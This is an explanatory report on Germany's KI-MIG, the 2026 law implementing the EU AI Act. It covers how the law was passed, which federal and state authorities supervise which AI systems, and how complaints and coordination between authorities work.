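# KI-MIG: Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act, and how far it departs from the EU approach

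## What the EU AI Act leaves to national law, and how the German law was made

The KI-MIG is the law under which German authorities enforce the European Union's AI Act. Its name is short for *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz*, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act. The law has been in force since 29 July 2026. It names the responsible authorities, gives them powers, and sets rules on fines, testing and advice. The default supervisor is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways.

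The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, although its duties start to apply in stages. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, and a national parliament cannot rewrite it. In spring 2026, the claim spread that Germany was taking a special path on AI. That claim easily conflates the KI-MIG with the German government's campaign in Brussels to take industrial AI out of the Act. Of the two, only the campaign could change what the Act requires.

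### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The government's bill for the KI-MIG, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), describes the Act's approach as risk-based, meaning that the duties increase with the harm a use of AI can do. The Act bans a few practices altogether, such as building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or surveillance footage.

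Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are legal. Their makers have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For some other systems, only transparency duties apply. A chatbot's maker has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to label it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. Almost no duties apply to the remaining systems, such as spam filters, though companies can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

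The European Commission enforces the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run. The KI-MIG, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), applies only to AI systems.

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. If a software firm in Munich sells a program that ranks job applications, and a hospital in Leipzig uses it to shortlist nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the firm. The hospital's duties include following the instructions for use and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

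A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it sits in. Annex III of the Act is the list of uses. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- education
- employment, including recruitment
- access to essential services, including credit scoring
- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

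Not everything in these areas counts. A program that performs only a narrow preparatory task can escape the high-risk category, unless it profiles people.

Annex I lists EU laws that govern product safety. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The annex has two sections, and the difference between them matters for almost all of the German debate. Section A contains the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices, among others. For these products, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, on top of the product law. Section B contains the laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways. For these products, the duties apply only indirectly, mainly through the product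 law once the EU has written AI requirements into it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU regulation amending the AI Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to the lead committee's report to the Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which is where makers of industrial robots will find their AI duties.

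### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a national law

The AI Act applies directly, but the EU has no officials of its own to enforce it for most AI systems, so the Act leaves four jobs to the member states.

Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, at least one notifying authority, and a single point of contact for the rest of Europe. Germany does this in sections 2, 3 and 6 of the KI-MIG.

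Article 74 ties the supervision of AI to the EU's existing system of product supervision and sets defaults for which authorities carry it out. For Section A products, the default is the authorities that already supervise those products. For banks and insurers, it is the financial supervisor. A member state may depart from these defaults under certain conditions, but a state that spreads AI supervision over many authorities is following the Act's own pattern. This is a reason not to call the German structure a special path.

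Article 99 requires member states to set penalties. The Act caps fines for the main violations, but it has no procedure for German authorities and courts to impose them, and it leaves gaps for lesser breaches. Sections 15 to 17 of the KI-MIG supply the procedure and fill the gaps. Article 57 also requires each state to provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test AI systems with an authority's guidance. Section 13 of the KI-MIG gives that task to the Federal Network Agency.

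There is also a constitutional reason for a German statute. Allowing inspectors to enter business premises restricts the inviolability of the home, a basic right that in Germany covers such premises too. The German constitution requires a law that restricts a basic right to name that right, and section 11 of the KI-MIG does so.

Market surveillance and notification are terms from product law, and a lift can illustrate both. Suppose a manufacturer fits its lifts with a camera and an AI system that holds the doors open when it detects a person. The system is a safety component because the doors would close on someone if it failed. Lifts are in Section A, and EU law requires an independent check before they go on sale, so the AI system is high-risk.

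Notification is the approval of independent testing companies. A company that wants to certify the AI in such lifts applies to a notifying authority, which under section 3 is the authority that already approves testing bodies for lifts. If the company meets the AI Act's requirements, the authority licenses it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The licence takes effect only if none of them objects.

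Market surveillance concerns the lifts themselves once they are on the market. If a lift's doors start closing on children, the authority that already supervises lifts takes up the case, because section 2 also makes it responsible for the AI in them. It can demand documents, test the system, and order the manufacturer to repair it or take it off the market. If the defect is not confined to Germany, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states without delay, which it does through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health under section 7.

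### From the missed deadline to the law in force

Germany was almost a year late. The main dates are these:

- 2 August 2025: the EU's deadline for naming the authorities passes without a German law.
- September 2025: the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation presents a draft.
- 11 February 2026: the cabinet adopts the bill. The industry association Bitkom calls the choice of the Federal Network Agency as the central body pragmatic.
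- 20 March: the Bundestag, the federal parliament, holds the first reading.
- 23 March: its digital committee hears ten experts.
- 27 March: the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the governments of the 16 states (the Länder) vote, gives its opinion and asks for simpler supervision.
- 11 June: the Bundestag passes the law with amendments.
- 10 July: the Bundesrat lets it through.
- 28 July: the Federal Law Gazette publishes it, six days after the signing.
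- 29 July: the law enters into force, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announces that it is taking up its new role with immediate effect.

In March, the experts spoke before the states had given their opinion because the government had marked the bill as particularly urgent when it sent it to the Bundesrat on 13 February. In such cases the constitution allows the government to send a bill to the Bundestag after three weeks without waiting for the states, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz did so on 9 March. The experts included Federal Network Agency president Klaus Müller, the heads of the federal data protection and cybersecurity authorities, and representatives of business, consumers and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

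The committee changed the bill on 10 June, one day before the final vote. The Bundesrat's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026) contains every change. The coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency, which is meant to keep the many authorities consistent, can now offer training and inspection advice on its own initiative. The committee also added a joint committee of federal and state authorities. Two new sections require the government to evaluate the supervisory structure after 18 months and again after three years, and create a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure. Commentary on the earlier drafts does not cover these changes. The committee also adapted the text to the move of machinery into Section B, although the Digital Omnibus was not yet law. The Council of the EU adopted the Omnibus on 29 June, according to the Rat der Europäischen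 Union's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026).

The Bundestag passed the law with only the votes of the governing coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD). The far-right AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, according to heise's *Bundestag passes AI law*, although the Left had abstained in committee a day earlier. The official minutes, the Bundestag's *Amtliches Protokoll* (2026), do not break down the vote by party, so they cannot confirm heise's account.

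The parties' reasons, as summarised in the Bundestag committee's report, have little to do with departing from the EU approach. The CDU/CSU praised the sandbox and the use of existing structures instead of new bureaucracy. The SPD pointed to the parliamentary groups' additions: the early evaluation, the joint committee with the states, and a promise that the digital committee would consult civil society and researchers every six months.

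The AfD objected to the cost. It said the law would create a new layer of bureaucracy, with 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency and 49 million euros of extra expense a year across six federal authorities and the 16 states. Both figures match the government's estimates in the bill. About two thirds of the annual cost, 33.1 million euros, falls on the states and municipalities, and the agency accounts for only a small part.

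The Greens complained that the government had acted too late and that supervision remained too weak, underfunded and insufficiently independent. Their 21-point resolution called for a public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use, an independent advisory board, and a ban on AI-based biometric identification in public spaces, among other measures. The coalition and the AfD voted it down. The Left welcomed the new authorities as overdue but objected that the leadership of the Federal Network Agency would also run the body that supervises AI in policing and other sensitive state functions. It thought this arrangement was unlikely to meet the Act's standard of independence. The AfD wanted less supervision, and the coalition kept the main structure of the law despite the objections from both sides.

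The last possible obstacle was the Bundesrat, where the states are represented. The law did not need its consent, but the Bundesrat could have called the mediation committee, in which both chambers negotiate over a disputed law. The Hamburg Senate (2026) recorded that it abstained on the question. Because a motion in the Bundesrat needs a majority of all votes, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against calling the committee. On 10 July, the last day it could call the committee, the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to.

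### Duties and exemptions

The government wrote in the bill that the law creates no new obligations for companies or citizens, because their obligations all follow from the AI Act. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the law as a one-to-one implementation of the EU's requirements. Both are right about the substance, because no section of the KI-MIG sets requirements for how companies must build, train or use AI systems.

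The government's statement that the law creates no new obligations is not quite right about procedure, because the law contains three small duties, each with a basis in the AI Act. Under section 14 of the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, providers must submit a plan before they test a high-risk system under real-world conditions, which largely repeats Article 60 of the Act. Under section 18, when a company closes down, the person in charge of the liquidation takes over the provider's duty to keep the technical documents. Article 18 of the Act asks the member states for a rule on this, but the German rule gives the duty to someone who would not otherwise have had it. Under section 20, providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure must enter themselves and the system in the new German register. The Act requires registration at national level, and the German law specifies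 who must register and what information they must provide. The Bundestag added this section in June, after the government had made its statement.

The law also does not exempt any sector, product or size of company from the AI Act. It exempts public bodies from fines, and state-level bodies that act as providers do not have to use the federal register, but their AI systems must still meet the same requirements under the Act.

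Exemptions were for the EU to decide. On 11 June the Bundestag also rejected a motion by the Left that would have asked the government to oppose any loosening of the AI Act at EU level. According to the Bundestag paper on the motion, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD had voted against it in committee, and the Greens and the Left had voted for it.

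## Which authority supervises which AI system

Section 2 of the KI-MIG determines which authority supervises which AI system. Its first paragraph makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for everything the law does not assign to another authority, and the following paragraphs contain the exceptions.

One question that does not appear in the German law comes before all the others. Since August 2026, the AI Act has reserved some systems for the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt and the amended AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, lead to this procedure:

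| Question | Supervisor if the answer is yes | KI-MIG | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did one company develop both a general-purpose AI model and the system that runs on it, or does the system belong to a very large online platform or search engine? | EU AI Office, for the provider and with exceptions | none | Article 75(1) requires it |
| Does the system belong to a product in Annex I, Section A? | The authority that already supervises the product | 2(2) | Article 74(3) sets this default |
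| Does it directly serve a regulated financial activity? | BaFin or another financial supervisor | 2(3) and (4) | Article 74(6) sets this default for high-risk systems; Article 70(1) permits the rest |
| Does a public body of a state or municipality supply or use it? | An authority chosen under state law | 2(6) | Article 70(1) permits it |
| Does a media company use it for journalism or advertising? | An authority chosen under state law | 2(8) | Article 70(1) permits it |
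| Is it a high-risk system for policing, border control, courts or elections? | AI market surveillance chamber | 2(5) | Article 74(8) requires a specially independent authority |
| Does a federal tax or customs authority use it to administer taxes or duties? | Federal Network Agency, which needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce | 2(7) | Article 70(1) permits it |
| None of these? | Federal Network Agency | 2(1) | Article 70(1) requires at least one authority |

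The KI-MIG itself ranks only two of these branches, placing state bodies before the chamber. Products and finance are near the top here because the AI Act sets a default for them. Article 70(1) lets a member state divide the work among several authorities to suit its own organisation, as long as they act independently and impartially. Germany used this freedom to create the branches for state bodies, media and taxes, for reasons that come from its constitution.

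The authority responsible for a system enforces the bans, the high-risk duties and the transparency duties. It can also check whether a company has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties start to apply only in 2027 and 2028. Until then, the authorities can enforce only the bans and the transparency duties.

A single system can have more than one supervisor because the company that sells it and the organisation that uses it may fall under different branches.

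### Recruitment software and medical devices

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) supervises the Munich firm that sells a program for ranking job applications. The program is not part of a regulated product, the firm is not a bank, a public body or a media company, and employment is not one of the chamber's areas. The AI Office is not responsible either if the firm built the program on another company's language model. The Federal Network Agency supervises most private uses in Annex III, and lists workers' management, critical infrastructure and education among its areas.

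Which authority supervises the hospital in Leipzig that uses the program depends on who runs the hospital. If a private company runs it, the Federal Network Agency supervises it too. A university hospital is a public body of the state of Saxony, so an authority chosen under Saxon law supervises how it uses the program.

The Munich firm has the same supervisor under a second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements. Under that act, when a high-risk AI system falls under both laws, the authority responsible under the AI Act also enforces the cybersecurity rules. The government mentions this rule in its reasons for the bill, printed by the Bundestag.

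A program that marks possible tumours on CT scans is a medical device and so, like the lift with the camera, a Section A product. Under section 2(2), the authorities that already supervise medical devices, mainly state authorities, are also responsible for the AI. If the manufacturer also runs an AI chatbot that answers questions about invoices, the Federal Network Agency supervises the chatbot because it has no connection with the device.

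Article 74(3) would have allowed Germany to choose a different authority for such products, provided it coordinated with the existing one. The government decided against this because manufacturers would then have had two supervisors. For some products the existing authority is the Federal Network Agency itself. It already supervises radio equipment, such as smart speakers and other wireless devices, so it also supervises the AI in them.

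Section 2(2) of the KI-MIG does not cover products listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) lists the Federal Motor Transport Authority among the supervisors under section 2, but cars are in Section B, so the vehicle authorities enforce any requirements for AI in cars under vehicle law. The same approach now applies to machinery.

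Product supervision is the main reason most of the law's cost falls on the states. In the bill, the government estimated that market surveillance under section 2 would cost the states 26.1 million euros a year, compared with 5.8 million for the Federal Network Agency and 2.1 million for BaFin. The figure for the states is extrapolated from a survey of states that carry out 76.5 percent of all state market surveillance.

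### Banks, insurers and brokers

BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, is responsible for an AI system if one of 25 listed types of company sells, introduces or uses it and the system is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The listed companies are all under BaFin's supervision and range from banks and insurers to crypto service providers and crowdfunding platforms.

A bank's credit scoring system meets both conditions, so BaFin supervises it. If the same bank buys the Munich firm's recruitment program, the Federal Network Agency supervises that program, because hiring staff is not a regulated financial activity.

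BaFin also supervises the AI of the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, because the AI Act gives the central bank no role in market surveillance. BaFin should report anything that matters for banking supervision to the central bank.

BaFin's remit is wider than the AI Act's default, which under Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems at institutions regulated by EU financial law. Section 2(3) of the KI-MIG adds companies that BaFin supervises only under German law, and AI systems that are not high-risk. For example, it covers a chatbot that gives a bank's customers investment advice. Investment advice is not on the Annex III list, so the chatbot would normally be subject only to transparency duties, but BaFin is still responsible for checking whether customers know they are talking to a machine. The government wanted BaFin to apply the AI Act and financial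 law together.

The one exception to the wider remit is the Versorgungsanstalt des Bundes und der Länder, the supplementary pension fund for public employees, where BaFin is responsible only for high-risk systems.

Some financial institutions, such as small regional insurers supervised by a German state, have a supervisor other than BaFin. Under section 2(4), that supervisor also oversees their AI systems. The final version of the law excludes several kinds of brokers from this rule, including insurance, investment and mortgage brokers. They are not on BaFin's list either, so the Federal Network Agency oversees their AI systems.

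Credit bureaus are not on the list. When a bank buys its scores from a bureau, BaFin supervises the bank's use of them, while the Federal Network Agency appears to remain responsible for the bureau as the provider. The law does not state this explicitly.

The municipal savings banks, the Sparkassen, are harder to assign because they fit two branches. They are public-law institutions owned by cities and districts, which suggests a state authority, but they are also banks supervised by BaFin. The KI-MIG does not specify which branch takes precedence. The AI Act supports assigning them to BaFin, at least for high-risk systems, because Article 74(6) makes the financial supervisor the default and the government stated in the bill that it was not using the option to name another authority. By the same reasoning, a university hospital's diagnostic software falls under the medical device authorities.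 Simmons & Simmons point out that the KI-MIG provides no binding way to resolve disagreements between authorities over such cases.

### Cities, police forces and courts

Section 2(6) removes the public bodies of the Länder (Germany's federal states), including municipalities, from federal supervision. The government argues that, under the constitution, the Länder are states in their own right and a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies.

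Software that a city uses to assess who is entitled to housing benefit is high-risk, because Annex III covers access to public benefits. An authority chosen under state law is responsible for the city's use of it, whereas the Federal Network Agency would be responsible if a federal agency used it. The Federal Network Agency probably remains responsible for the private company that sold the software, since the constitutional reason for state supervision does not apply to a private company. But section 2(6) refers to all cases in which a state body uses an AI system, without distinguishing the user from the seller.

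The law sets up the AI market surveillance chamber, a three-member body inside the Federal Network Agency, to supervise high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, courts, and elections. The chamber also supervises biometric systems used for these purposes. Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires member states to assign this work either to the data protection authorities or to another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. Germany chose the second option, and critics doubt that the chamber is independent enough.

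The rule for state bodies takes precedence over the chamber's jurisdiction, so federal and state police have different supervisors. If the Federal Police uses face recognition to look for suspects in recordings from a railway station, the chamber supervises the system. If the Bavarian police uses the same software on the same recordings, an authority chosen under Bavarian law supervises it. That authority must also meet the conditions of Article 74(8) of the AI Act. The simplest way for a state to comply is to choose its data protection authority, because the Act expressly accepts these authorities.

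The chamber supervises AI in only a small part of German policing and justice, since most police officers work for the states and most courts are state courts. It covers federal bodies such as the Federal Police, the Federal Criminal Police Office, the asylum office and the federal courts, as well as private companies whose systems are meant to influence how people vote.

Even there, the chamber cannot review whether officers were allowed to use face recognition in a particular investigation. Section 4(5) excludes that question because the courts can already review it. According to the government, the chamber may still check that the police have documented such a use.

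The KI-MIG does not name a state authority to supervise the AI systems of cities, police forces or other state bodies. Each of the 16 states has to choose one under its own law, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that a state may also delegate this supervision to the agency. The agency lists the states' media authorities as responsible for media companies.

People can look up the authority for a particular city or police force on the Federal Network Agency's website. Section 6 requires every market surveillance authority to send its contact details to the agency, which must publish them there. Someone who only wants to complain does not need to know which authority is responsible, because under section 8 the agency accepts complaints about any AI system, passes them on and tells the person who is responsible.

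### The finance ministry's right to take over

The tax office most people deal with is a state authority, so the rules for state bodies apply to it. Section 2(7) covers federal authorities that administer taxes and duties, such as customs and the Federal Central Tax Office.

The Federal Network Agency may investigate these authorities on its own. But if it finds grounds to believe that customs is using an AI system in breach of the Act, it needs the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance before it can take enforcement action. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline, and if they have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry.

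The government justified this by citing the constitution, which protects the position of the federal finance administration. The transfer is meant to prevent a disagreement from leaving a breach of EU law uncorrected.

The arrangement is weak because the finance ministry is also the superior of the authorities in question. It can withhold its agreement, wait for the deadline to pass and then decide the case itself. The government responds in the bill that the ministry must act independently and impartially once it takes over, as Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires, but Section 2(7) contains no safeguard to ensure this. Of all the branches, this one fits the AI Act least well, although it covers few systems. The pension fund for public employees benefits from the same rule where the Federal Network Agency supervises it.

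### A newspaper's image generator

Section 2(8) covers media service providers, as the European Media Freedom Act defines them, that use AI for journalism or advertising, such as a newspaper that illustrates an article with an AI-generated picture. An authority chosen under state law supervises them and would mainly check whether they meet transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

The government wanted to protect the freedom of the media. It expects the states to give the task to authorities that are independent of the government, as the existing media authorities are, so that media companies do not get an additional supervisor. It estimated the cost to the media authorities at 621,000 euros a year. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, keeps its own system of supervision because it operates under federal law.

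Which authority supervises an AI system depends on how the system is actually used, not on what else it can do. To decide whether a use is journalistic, the government refers to court rulings on data protection law, which define journalism as publishing information, opinions or ideas for an indefinite audience. Journalism includes research, editing and archiving, but it requires at least some editorial work of one's own. If a newspaper uses an image generator for an internal staff presentation, the Federal Network Agency is responsible. The agency is also responsible when a furniture shop puts an AI-generated advertisement on its own website, because the shop is not a media company.

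The company that makes the image generator is usually not a media company either. The Federal Network Agency supervises it if it built the generator on another company's model, and the AI Office in Brussels supervises it if it developed the model itself.

### What the AI Office supervises

The AI Office has long been responsible for general-purpose AI models. The 2024 version of Article 75 also let it monitor systems that a company had built on its own model, but this power was not exclusive. The Digital Omnibus made it exclusive. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* says the change applies from 2 August 2026, which is four days after the KI-MIG entered into force.

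The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of two kinds of AI system. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as an AI assistant inside a large social network.

For the group built on a developer's own model, Article 75(1) has four exceptions, in which the national authorities remain responsible:

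- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police and border authorities, and financial institutions' systems that directly serve their financial business
- systems for the administration of justice

ChatGPT is a typical example of a system the AI Office supervises, because OpenAI developed both the chatbot and the models behind it. The AI Office would also supervise the recruitment program if a general-purpose model's developer, rather than the Munich firm, sold the program. The medical device authorities would still supervise a tumour detection program even if its maker had trained the model, and BaFin would still supervise a bank's credit scoring even if the bank had built it on its own model.

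The European Commission's exclusive power covers providers, and deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. The Federal Network Agency therefore still supervises a German company that uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants, while the Commission supervises OpenAI as the provider of the same system.

The exception for the police in Article 75 refers to AI systems *provided by* law enforcement authorities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes it more broadly, as covering AI systems used for law enforcement. If the Federal Police buys a system that a company built on its own general-purpose model, the wording of Article 75 suggests that the AI Office supervises the company and the German chamber supervises the police.

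National authorities can still ask the AI Office to act. If a German authority has good reason to suspect a breach involving a reserved system, it can send a reasoned request through the Federal Network Agency, Germany's single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Before the AI Office bans or restricts a system in a national market, it must notify that country's authority.

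If a case stays in Germany but the authority cannot finish examining a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. The AI Office must hand over whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

None of this required a change to the KI-MIG. The law still names the Federal Network Agency as responsible for everything not assigned elsewhere, but an EU regulation takes precedence over it. The agency therefore has less to supervise than section 2 suggests, and the systems it does not supervise include some of the most widely used chatbots.

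### Who approves the certification bodies

Section 3 deals with the companies that certify high-risk AI systems before sale. It covers Section A products and biometrics. Providers of other Annex III systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, do the conformity assessment themselves, so there is no outside certifier to approve.

The AI Act makes the notifying authority responsible for assessing whether certification bodies are competent, monitoring them, licensing them and notifying the other member states. Article 28(2) allows a member state to leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. In Germany this is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS), which checks the competence of laboratories and testing companies in many fields.

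For Section A products such as lifts, the existing notifying authorities grant certification bodies their licences, and whoever already assesses and monitors them continues to do so. The DAkkS is involved only where it already has this role. For medical devices, the notifying authority is the Zentralstelle der Länder für Gesundheitsschutz bei Arzneimitteln und Medizinprodukten, a joint body of the states.

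Under a separate rule for cable cars, the states choose the notifying authority. The Bavarian building and transport ministry is the notifying authority for cable cars themselves throughout Germany, but it formally acts on loan to the federal government, so the general rule would not have made it responsible for the AI in them.

Where the product law provides for a single approval procedure, the amended AI Act allows a certification body to use it instead of applying twice (*Digital omnibus on AI*, 2026).

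Biometrics had no existing arrangement to build on. Under section 3(4), the DAkkS assesses and monitors certification bodies in this field. The market surveillance authority that Germany has to name under the Cyber Resilience Act licenses them. The KI-MIG was ready before Germany had named that authority, so the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, fills the role until it does. Section 3(2) limits the BSI's role to biometrics and to this interim period, although Simmons & Simmons describe it as the notifying authority for high-risk AI systems in general.

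A company that wants to certify face recognition software would first have to satisfy the DAkkS and then get its licence from the BSI.

It could not use that licence for software intended for the police. When law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs outside certification, the market surveillance authority itself must certify it under Article 43 of the AI Act. For the Federal Police, the government's bill assigns this role to the Federal Network Agency, which does not need a licence for it. For the Bavarian police, the role falls under the same article to the authority chosen under Bavarian law. In both cases, the same authority certifies the system before use and has to investigate if it later goes wrong.

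## How the authorities are coordinated, and why the states wanted a single supervisor

The KI-MIG divides AI supervision among several federal authorities and the 16 states. To coordinate them, it sets up a coordination centre (section 5), a single contact point (section 6) and a complaints office (section 8), all at the Federal Network Agency. Sections 9 and 10 require the authorities to share information. None of these rules lets one authority overrule another. The states wanted to hand much of the work to the agency, but the federal government refused.

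### What the coordination centre can and cannot do

Section 5 of the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt gives the centre five tasks:

- support other authorities with expertise in complex decisions, if they ask for it
- coordinate the authorities and work towards uniform answers to legal questions that come up in every sector, such as what counts as an AI system
- make it easier to draw up voluntary codes of conduct
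- involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states regularly
- provide training, general information and recommendations for inspections

The support is also open to the authorities that approve certification bodies and to the accreditation body DAkkS. A change in June extended it to the authorities that supervise machinery.

The law allows the centre to set up committees and names one in particular, a federal-state committee on AI. Its members are the market surveillance authorities and the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act. The finance ministry is not a member, although it can take over cases about AI at customs. According to the Bundestag committee's report, the members should discuss actual cases, but the results are not binding. The report assumes that the centre will set up this committee, whereas section 5 only says that it may.

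If the police in Bavaria and Saxony use the same program, the two state supervisors may disagree about whether it is high-risk. The centre can give its opinion, put the case before the committee and publish a recommendation. If both supervisors still keep to their positions, the program is treated as high-risk in Bavaria but not in Saxony.

The federal government attributes this limit to the constitution, which separates federal from state administration. It told the states that the ban on mixed administration prevents the Federal Network Agency from deciding for a state authority, so the centre can only advise and support (Bundesregierung, 2026). Section 5 gives the centre no power over BaFin either, although BaFin is a federal authority and this reason does not apply to it.

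### The path of a complaint

Suppose a nurse applies for a job at the university hospital in Leipzig in 2028, when the high-risk duties for recruitment software apply. The hospital uses the Munich firm's program to rank applicants. The hospital rejects her within minutes, and she suspects that no human looked at her application.

She complains to the Federal Network Agency. Because the hospital is a public body of Saxony, the agency forwards the complaint to the authority chosen under Saxon law, or to a central contact if Saxony has named one, and tells her it has done so. If she also claims that the program itself is faulty, the agency keeps that part of the case, because it supervises the firm.

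If the complaint is also relevant to a body that protects fundamental rights and has its own powers under Article 77 of the AI Act, the agency sends it to that body too. Section 8 does not require the agency to tell the nurse it has done so, though data protection law may.

The Saxon authority would check whether the hospital had assigned competent staff to oversee the program. It could also take up the case if the hospital refused to explain the program's role in the decision. The Bundestag committee clarified in June that the supervisors' tasks cover the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act.

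If the authority finds a breach, section 9(3) requires it to inform the body that oversees the hospital, such as a state ministry, and give that body a reasonable time to comment before acting against the hospital. The authority can skip the comment period if the case is urgent or the public interest requires it. This exception does not apply to police and other law enforcement authorities, so the bodies that oversee them always get the chance to comment first.

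If the nurse complains directly to the Saxon authority, it handles the case and sends the Federal Network Agency a copy. The agency therefore receives complaints from the whole country and could notice if applicants in several states complained about the same program.

It has no duty to look for such patterns. The Greens called for one in the resolution that the committee rejected in June, along with binding deadlines for handling complaints and a way for people to follow their case. Section 8 sets no deadline and does not require any authority to tell the nurse how her case ended.

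The single contact point does a similar job for authorities abroad. If the AI Office or an Austrian authority has a question about a German case, it can write to the Federal Network Agency, which passes the question on. The German authorities also report through the agency, using its electronic forms, for most of the reports that the AI Act requires. BaFin may report directly to EU institutions and other member states if there are legal obstacles to going through the agency.

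### What the authorities have to tell each other

Section 9 requires the supervisors to share findings that could matter for each other's work. When a case falls within the responsibilities of several supervisors, they must also tell each other what measures they intend to take. In the nurse's case, the Saxon authority would tell the Federal Network Agency before taking action over the program, and the agency would tell the Saxon authority before ordering the firm to change the program.

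The supervisors must also involve the data protection authorities, the cybersecurity authority and the Federal Cartel Office where a case affects their work. All of these authorities may exchange personal data and trade secrets, but only if strictly necessary for their tasks. They may use the information in their own proceedings, so a document that a company gives to one authority can end up in a case run by another.

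BaFin's staff have a separate duty of secrecy, which continues after they leave. They may pass confidential information to authorities that need it under the AI Act, and to the European Central Bank and the Bundesbank for banking supervision.

Section 10 has more detailed rules for cybersecurity. If the authority for the Cyber Resilience Act suspects that a high-risk AI system does not meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, it informs the responsible AI supervisor. The supervisor then decides whether to act and reports back the result. For now, the Federal Office for Information Security also serves as the authority for the Cyber Resilience Act.

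The cybersecurity authority and the Federal Network Agency also draw up common requirements for how supervisors check the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. BaFin writes its own requirements for financial companies, with the agreement of both authorities. The common requirements are the closest the law comes to a common standard for inspections, but the law does not specify what happens if a state authority ignores them.

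### What the states asked for

The states did not think coordination would be enough. In its opinion of 27 March, the Bundesrat (2026) asked the government to delete section 2(2), which leaves AI in regulated products to the existing product authorities. The Federal Network Agency would then have supervised AI in lifts, toys and medical devices as well, under the derogation in Article 74(3) of the AI Act.

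The government's guiding principle was that each product should have one authority. The Bundesrat considered this a mistake for AI, because it would duplicate structures at federal and state level and leave the states with the cost.

The Bundesrat also asked the government to consider giving the agency sole responsibility for the AI Act's prohibitions. The Act bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. Under section 2(2) of the KI-MIG, the officials who check toys for loose parts and toxic paint also have to judge whether a talking doll does this. The Bundesrat argued that the states would have to develop extra expertise for such cases. It added that Article 74(3) of the Act assigns only high-risk systems to the product authorities, so the bill went further than the Act's default.

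The Bundesrat wanted a clause that would let the states transfer supervision of cities, state police forces and other state bodies to the Federal Network Agency by treaty. Otherwise, it warned, the 16 states would each build up the same technical expertise, compete for the same few specialists and risk interpreting the Act differently. Differing interpretations would undermine the purpose of an EU regulation, which is to have the same rules everywhere. The Bundesrat also cited a December 2025 agreement in which the chancellor and the heads of the state governments named the AI Act as a suitable area for pooling work.

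The Bundesrat's best example was tax software, which one state develops for use by tax offices in all the states. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment made in the state that developed the program should count everywhere, as long as the other states used the program unchanged. German data protection law already has a similar rule for tax software.

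The states wanted to simplify the supervision of banks too. They asked for BaFin to supervise all AI connected, even indirectly, with a bank's regulated business, and suggested that it could take over the bank's remaining AI systems as well. A bank would then no longer have to work out which of two authorities was responsible for each system.

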